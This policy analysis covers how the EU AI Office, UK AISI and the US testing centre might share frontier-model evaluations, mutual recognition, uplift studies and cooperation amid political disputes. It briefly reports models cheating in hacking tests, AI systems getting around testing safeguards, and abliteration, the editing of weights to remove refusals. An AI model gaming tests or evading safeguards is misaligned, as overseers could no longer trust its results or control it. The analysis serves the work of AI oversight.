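In its Action Plan, the European Commission promised criteria for third-party evaluators "for the purpose of the Code". It said it would clarify the qualification requirements and help evaluators exchange methods, but it did not include the criteria in its list of actions on frontier AI that have dates.

The plan does not specify whether a foreign government's institute can qualify, whether the AI Office will approve evaluators in advance or leave the choice to developers, or whether several partial tests can together count as one adequate evaluation. The last question is important for UK AISI, which is unlikely to cover every risk in two weeks.

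Most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU, so strict criteria that favour European ones could leave few that qualify. A developer could then more easily say that it looked for an evaluator and found nobody. The Commission could still be tempted by such criteria, since it wants more of this expertise inside the EU, but it would do better to accept foreign public institutes for the risks they know well and to specify what their reports must contain.

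### From common methods to mutual recognition

Common methods require the least agreement. Two institutes use the same tasks, software or scoring rules, but each runs its own test and draws its own conclusions. The United Kingdom and the United States still work together in this way. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment, listed by UK AISI, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American ones. UK AISI has also made parts of its testing software public in an Engineering Playbook. It designed the playbook so that other organisations can use single components or copy the whole structure, which could save the EU evaluation capacity a lot of engineering work.

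The next step is for the AI Office to accept a foreign report as evidence and decide how much it proves, as it would with a developer's own tests. This does not need a treaty. The Code already requires external evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, relevant to real use and repeatable by others, and the AI Office could use these criteria as a checklist. It would want to know whether UK AISI tested the version on sale in Europe, how many attempts it made, and whether anybody had read the transcripts. Reading the transcripts is particularly important for hacking tests, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its own.

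With mutual recognition, the AI Office would give up that discretion. If UK AISI had tested a model properly, the developer could insist that the EU requirement was met. The arrangement would be one-sided, because neither the United Kingdom nor the US federal government requires developers to have their models tested, so neither has a requirement that a European test could satisfy. UK AISI would also have to start issuing something like a pass or a fail, which it has deliberately avoided.

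Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies from a non-EU country to do the work of the EU's "notified bodies" if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. Notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, before those systems go on sale. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act, in which the provider assesses the model and the Commission supervises the provider. That chapter has no notified bodies or certificates, so Article 39 does not provide a legal basis for mutual recognition of tests on these models.

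An agreement under Article 39 might therefore let a British laboratory certify a face-recognition product for the EU market, but it would not let UK AISI approve a frontier model. For the same reason, the AI Office can use a UK AISI report without such an agreement. The right aim for now is for the AI Office to accept shared test results as evidence, since this would save most of the work that mutual recognition could save and the AI Office could still reject a bad test.

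### The standards being written

The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States are all writing guidance on testing, but their documents will have different legal effects.

In the EU, a harmonised standard has the strongest effect. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The European standards bodies have worked mainly on high-risk systems, so developers of frontier models still rely on the Code. The Commission can also issue guidance on how it interprets the Act. Its evaluator criteria will probably take this form, which it can revise much faster than a formal standard.

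The British effort to develop better practices for frontier AI development began on 12 October 2026. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to help, partly because risks now appear while a company is still building a model. UK AISI does not intend to make these practices compulsory, but they could later contribute to formal standards.

CAISSI's draft of 24 November, NIST SP 2400-801, covers a narrower subject, how to measure uplift. It follows a NIST draft on automated benchmarks, which Smith (2026) reported in February in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Both drafts are voluntary guidance.

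Uplift is probably the best subject for a shared method. The Code lists human uplift studies among its examples of suitable evaluations, and its definition of biological risk includes whether a model makes an attack much easier for people who could not otherwise carry one out. Uplift studies try to measure that effect. In a simple hypothetical study, 50 people attempt a harmless laboratory planning task using only the internet, and another 50 also use the model. If 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second succeed, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points.

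All three bodies could agree on how to recruit participants, what the first group may use and how to report uncertainty, but they would use the results for different purposes. CAISI would ask whether the model threatens American national security, and UK AISI would advise the developer on its safeguards. The AI Office would have to decide whether the developer was justified in calling the risk acceptable. Agreeing on a common limit, such as 15 points, would be much harder than agreeing on the method, because only the AI Office could enforce it.

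Under the Code, international work can already affect how developers comply with EU law in two ways. Developers may be able to rely on international standards that address the same matters as the Code. When they list a model's possible risks, they also have to consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code names the Network as an example. The AI Office could therefore give the Network's findings about new risks some legal weight without a new agreement.

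### The argument about duplicate testing

Developers' main complaint is that several governments may ask them to do the same work. Each test takes computing power and engineers' time, and can delay a launch. Different forms and definitions add work without improving safety. CEPA warns of a "patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes" in an article whose author holds a Google fellowship. Google has an interest in the question, but the concern is reasonable. The Code itself allows signatories to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

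Much of the paperwork is avoidable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a single template for developers that draws on both the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The AI Office and UK AISI could similarly agree on a single report format, with an annex for anything that only EU law requires.

Repeating the tests themselves is easier to defend. In the Network's pilot exercise, the three institutes discovered the flaws behind their differing mathematics scores only because they had all run the test. Even some industry work supports repetition. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which frontier developers set up, describes outside assessments that examine a developer's safety claims with methods the developer did not use. UK AISI has also found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured abilities, so a second team that uses more computing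 power may find a danger the first missed.

The AI Office can catch errors in a foreign test report by rerunning only some of the tasks. Suppose the report covers 100 tasks and the grader is faulty on 10 of them. If the AI Office reruns 20 tasks chosen at random, it has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one faulty task. If only 3 are faulty, the chance drops to about half. The evaluators still have to notice the fault, so they should use a separate grader. Rerunning a fifth of the tasks is a good compromise for routine tests. The AI Office should rerun more when a result decides whether the model is safe enough to sell, and less when the test is a human study that takes months.

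### One model in three systems

In this hypothetical case, an American developer that has signed the Code plans to release a frontier model in the EU and elsewhere on the same 44-day timetable as before.

The developer has already paid an independent evaluator to run a biological uplift study with several hundred people on a nearly finished version of its model. Nobody repeats the study, because all three governments can read the report. They would need at least a partial new study if the final version were much more capable than the one the participants used.

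| Test | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Done once or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift study | Reads the evaluator's report | Reads the evaluator's report | Reads it in the Model Report | Once |
| Classified hacking benchmark | Runs it | Does not see the result | Sees a blacked-out entry | Once |
| 100 unclassified hacking tasks | CAISSI runs all 100 | UK AISI runs all 100 | AI Office reruns 20 | Repeated |
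| Loss of control | No test | UK AISI tests | Accepts the British report as evidence | Once |
| Safeguards against jailbreaking | No test | UK AISI tests in English | AI Office tests in six other languages | Repeated in new languages |
| Harmful manipulation | No test | No test | Second outside evaluator tests for the Code | Once |
| The company's internal controls | Private auditor checks | No check | Reads what the developer files | Once |

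The developer asks UK AISI for permission to include UK AISI's reports on hacking, loss of control and safeguards in the Model Report. UK AISI agrees after removing the exact jailbreaks. The developer names UK AISI as an external evaluator for hacking and loss of control, and explains that ten working days were enough because UK AISI already had the tests ready.

The AI Office accepts the loss-of-control report after reading a sample of the transcripts. It is less sure about the hacking results, because UK AISI had limited each attempt to a fairly small computing budget. After launch, the Office picks 20 of the 100 hacking tasks at random and reruns them with five times the budget per attempt. The model had solved 11 of these 20 in UK AISI's test. It now solves the same 11 and seven more.

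Seven gains and no losses would rarely happen by chance, so the developer's estimate of the hacking risk is probably too low. CAISI and UK AISI could only recommend better safeguards. The AI Office asks the developer to redo its risk assessment and update the Model Report. If the developer refuses, the Office can order it to reduce the risk. With the developer's consent, the Office also sends the 20 longer runs to UK AISI, which raises the computing budget before testing the next model.

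## Keeping cooperation going when governments disagree

In autumn 2026, UK AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days because the White House had asked developers to hold them back. The US-UK agreement did not prevent this. A partnership that included the EU would probably face more disputes, because the EU enforces a law that the US government opposes. Whether it could survive them depends on what each government wants from testing and how much of the work needs everyone's consent.

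### What each government wants

When Howard Lutnick relaunched the American testing centre in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", FedScoop reported. The relaunch also gave the centre the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. President Trump has since gone further. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to Uuk, Trump has also called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

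The United States and the EU were already in dispute over digital law before enforcement of the AI Act began. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. A large fine on an American AI developer would probably make this dispute worse.

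The US government still wants to know what AI models can do. It has built a classified hacking benchmark, and Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. The US would therefore be more likely to accept a European proposal to measure a danger together than one to limit it.

The US midterm elections may have helped cooperation a little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. EU officials hope that a weaker president will be easier to persuade. Congress can question officials and change the testing centre's budget, but the president still directs the departments that a European partner would deal with.

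The EU wants to enforce its law, depend less on others and win support for global rules, but these aims are hard to reconcile. Commissioner Virkkunen has acknowledged the American view that international regulation would hold back innovation. She replied that good regulation creates the trust innovation needs, and promised to keep enforcing the Act while seeking an international agreement. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, is more cautious about new rules. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report, she and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate more heavily, because of the possible cost if other countries did not follow.

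In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* to the European Parliament in September, von der Leyen (2026) focused mainly on independence and argued that Europe need not develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this argument a major shift from the previous year. A continent that plans to rely on other countries' models has more reason to test them, but its evaluators need access that others can withhold. In July, Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the EU as relying on negotiated access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

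The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists among its initiatives a meeting with the main frontier developers and continued work with "like-minded partners" on model evaluation, verification and early warning. According to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), the partners von der Leyen had in mind included Canada and the UK.

The UK wants to keep its access to American developers while moving closer to Europe, including through the planned digital partnership. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails for it: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI is kept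 from people who would misuse it.

Burnham needs American support for the Compact, because the United States belongs to the G20, and he needs American cooperation to keep UK AISI supplied with models. He is therefore unlikely to side with the EU if it fines an American developer, so the EU should try to keep its work with UK AISI out of such disputes.

### Two readings of the changes at CAISSI

CAISI lost two directors in 2026, stopped publishing its test reports and began to answer informally to the White House. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

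Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees will influence findings in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or suppress results that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps funding, from moving closer to the president.

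A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to the report relayed by Reuters. Around April, Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

Both readings could be right. The request to withhold models from UK AISI came from Cairncross's office, so a European official who negotiates with CAISSI may now be dealing indirectly with the people who decide on foreign access. If those people made a promise, the Commerce Department would be less likely to be overruled a month later.

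The loss of independence, however, probably matters more to a foreign partner. Even when CAISI shares a result, a partner cannot easily tell whether the White House has held part of it back. More money would not solve that problem. A permanent director and a return to regular publication would be better signs that the centre had recovered.

The EU also has to work out whom to approach in the US government. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar", to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the American lead in AI. The Commerce Department, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton can now all claim some authority over AI, so an understanding with one may not bind the others.

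### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal. The text, available as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. It contains three requests:

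- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

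The wording is softer than it first appears. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing but do not say who would make it mandatory. They ask the UN's members only to explore an institution, so a government could sign without accepting that anyone should inspect its developers.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with von der Leyen for the Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany and Spain. The number of countries rose to 21 by the next day and 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language article *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China were not among them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also listed the UK, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September.

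The launch list included only five of the Network's ten members: Canada, the EU, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Any institution that resulted from the call would have started without the United States and the United Kingdom, the two governments that founded public model testing.

The American absence fits Trump's opposition to international rules, but Britain's is harder to explain because Burnham had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20. He may have preferred to lead his own initiative, or to avoid irritating Washington while UK AISI was having trouble getting models. The British position has since moved closer to the call. In their November statement, published by the Cabinet Office, the British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce international cooperation.

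The UK, France and Japan also signed a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the call as part of its groundwork. In the declaration, signed on 9 November, governments and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include testing tools and protocols. They mention the Network as a way to make methods and results easier to compare. They will also explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help, but they don't propose a new international institution.

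| Initiative | Who backs it | What it would mean for testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | The Commission and, by 25 September, 26 countries | Mandatory tests before release; possibly an institution that enables verification | Published; the institution is still an idea |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments, including the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies | A common framework, comparable findings and shared tools | Signed; the framework is still to come |
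| Manchester Compact | The UK | Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Planned for the G20 in 2027 |

The Commission was not on the Paris list that the Dutch government published on 10 November. It may have been late, since other governments joined after the first announcement. It may also have wanted the Council's approval, because a commitment to build a framework with other countries looks more like policy than a general appeal does. If the declaration is still open for signature, the EU should ask the Council for permission to sign it. Its signatories include the UK and several leading developers, and European evaluators need help from both.

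### An institution or a stronger network

Researchers studying the Network have mostly recommended smaller steps than creating a new institution. In 2024 Adan and colleagues advised the members to concentrate on work they could not do as well separately, and Thurnherr later proposed sharing low-risk information by default. Both proposals build on work the institutes already do, and neither needs a treaty.

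The call proposes an institution with three jobs. The Network already does part of the first by developing common testing standards. The second, verification, requires access to models, records and perhaps data centres. The Network has no right to such access, and governments would probably need a treaty to create one. The third is a job for political leaders, because a testing institute can discover that a model has crossed a threshold but can't convene 30 heads of government to decide how to respond.

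A new institution would therefore not need its own laboratory. The Network could continue to measure what models can do, and the institution could bring governments together when the results were alarming. This division would also avoid a wait of several years, because the technical work could continue while diplomats argued about the institution's powers.

Uuk reports that Canada has proposed a "Technology Stability Board", and that The Future Society and other campaign groups have urged EU leaders to support it for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate national financial regulators and which cannot bind them. If Canada has something similar in mind, the board would suit Britain's G20 presidency and would be easier for governments to accept than an inspectorate, but a country could ignore it.

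Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN at once, according to Uuk. This is sensible while nobody knows which will produce anything, but the AI Office should not send its few evaluators to all three. Diplomats can attend most of these meetings, and an evaluator can join when the subject is how to run or report a test.

### Obstacles to a multilateral network

A wider network would still depend on a few American companies for most of the models it wanted to test before release. The Paris Declaration partly addresses this, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it although the US government did not. They committed to support evaluation by qualified independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. Anthropic appeared to comply with the White House's request in September, so a company's promise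 may hold only while its government does not strongly object.

The members' skills are very unequal. If two or three institutes do all the testing and the rest only receive results, the capable institutes will have little reason to continue. Specialisation would help, because an institute that could not run a difficult hacking test could still test whether a model's safeguards work in the institute's own language, which UK AISI would struggle to do alone.

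Regional groups could also share the work of learning how to test AI systems. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries are in the EU, and Norway has just agreed to exchange testing practice with UK AISI. Through Norway, British methods could reach several small member states without each having to negotiate separately with the UK.

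Findings become harder to keep secure as membership grows. If every member had a 2 percent chance of leaking a particular finding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent with three members, 18 percent with ten and 41 percent with 26. Real members differ, and one careless institute could be a bigger risk than the rest combined, but adding members still raises the risk. The best response is to share in tiers, so that every member could receive the method, but only members that need the finding and can store it securely would receive the details.

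China is not a member of the Network, although Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models. Inviting it to join would probably drive the United States away, since countering authoritarian influence is one of Washington's stated aims in taking part. Members might also share less with a Chinese delegation present. But an agreement on dangerous models without China would miss a large share of the models that anyone can download.

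Governments can deal with China in the UN, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and keep the Network for technical work. Agreeing with China on an emergency contact or a definition of a serious incident would reveal little about how anyone tests. Evaluators can also test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission, as CAISI and UK AISI did when they assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026.

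Consensus decisions are slow, and any member can weaken a text by threatening not to sign it. The usual solution is to let a small group start and others join later, as happened with two of this autumn's initiatives. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and invited others to join. The Dutch government's list the next morning had nine, with the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone added.

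The drawback of starting with a small group is that latecomers get rules they did not help write, and they may reopen the text. The Dutch version of the Paris Declaration adds "verification" to the urgent priorities listed in the Canadian version, which suggests that the wording was still changing while governments signed. A testing group should fix its method before it starts, let new members join for the next exercise, and review the method after each exercise. If the founders also publish what a new member must contribute, they will find it harder to keep someone out for political reasons.

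### Designing for a quarrel

Governments can't write an agreement that prevents political disputes, but they can limit how much work a dispute stops. Four safeguards would help in different circumstances:

| Safeguard | If Washington withholds new models | If CAISSI's leaders change again | If the EU fines an American developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts between technical staff | Work on methods can continue | Helps if contacts belong to posts, not people | Helps unless superiors forbid contact |
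| Several routes to models | Helps only if some routes avoid American companies | Helps | Helps with other developers' models |
| Fixed review dates | Guarantees a meeting, not access | Helps if the agreement continues by default | Gives both sides a reason to wait |
| Work on open-weight models | Work continues | Work continues | Work continues |

Technical contacts are the cheapest of these, and they can continue below the political level, as American help with the Network's 2025 hacking test showed. Each body should name a lead and a deputy for every main risk, who should speak with their counterparts on a fixed day each month. Otherwise the calls will lapse as soon as everyone is busy. The staff should discuss methods but not ongoing enforcement cases, so that their superiors have less reason to cancel the calls after a fine.

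Having several routes to a model gives limited protection if the US government can block them all at once. An EU evaluator might get the same model through its own contract, through INESIA and through a joint test with UK AISI. If each route failed independently at 30 percent of launches, all three would fail at less than 3 percent of launches. But if the US government also blocked all three at one launch in ten, the evaluator would have no access at about 12 percent of launches, and adding three more routes that the US could block would lower that only to about 10 percent. The EU therefore gains most from a route that the US government does not control, such as an early-testing agreement with the French developer Mistral, which would give it practice with unreleased models, though not with the American ones that worry it most.

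A review date is useful only if the arrangement continues by default. An arrangement that expires after two years unless both sides renew it can lapse because one side has no director to sign the renewal. The same vacancy would not end an arrangement that continues until one side withdraws in writing. The EU and its partners should therefore agree to meet every year, with automatic continuation and a notice period of perhaps 60 days, as in the 1991 competition agreement. They should also commit to an extra meeting within two weeks of any interruption in access. In the hypothetical release timetable, foreign testers had a model for only 14 days, so they would have missed the whole test if access had been blocked for as long as it was this autumn.

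Open-weight models are the best protection against a complete halt in cooperation. Once evaluators have downloaded a model, no government can take it back, and no developer can limit the number of attempts or read the test questions. Evaluators can also study threats that do not arise in the same way with closed models, such as abliteration, in which someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Paris signatories named abliteration as a risk that developers should address, and the AI Office and UK AISI could measure how much time and money it takes.

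Testing open-weight models can't replace early access to closed ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so a European team that tested only open-weight models would be preparing for dangers that had already appeared elsewhere. But testing them would still keep the team's software working and its staff in practice, so the team could start testing an unreleased model as soon as access returned after a political dispute.
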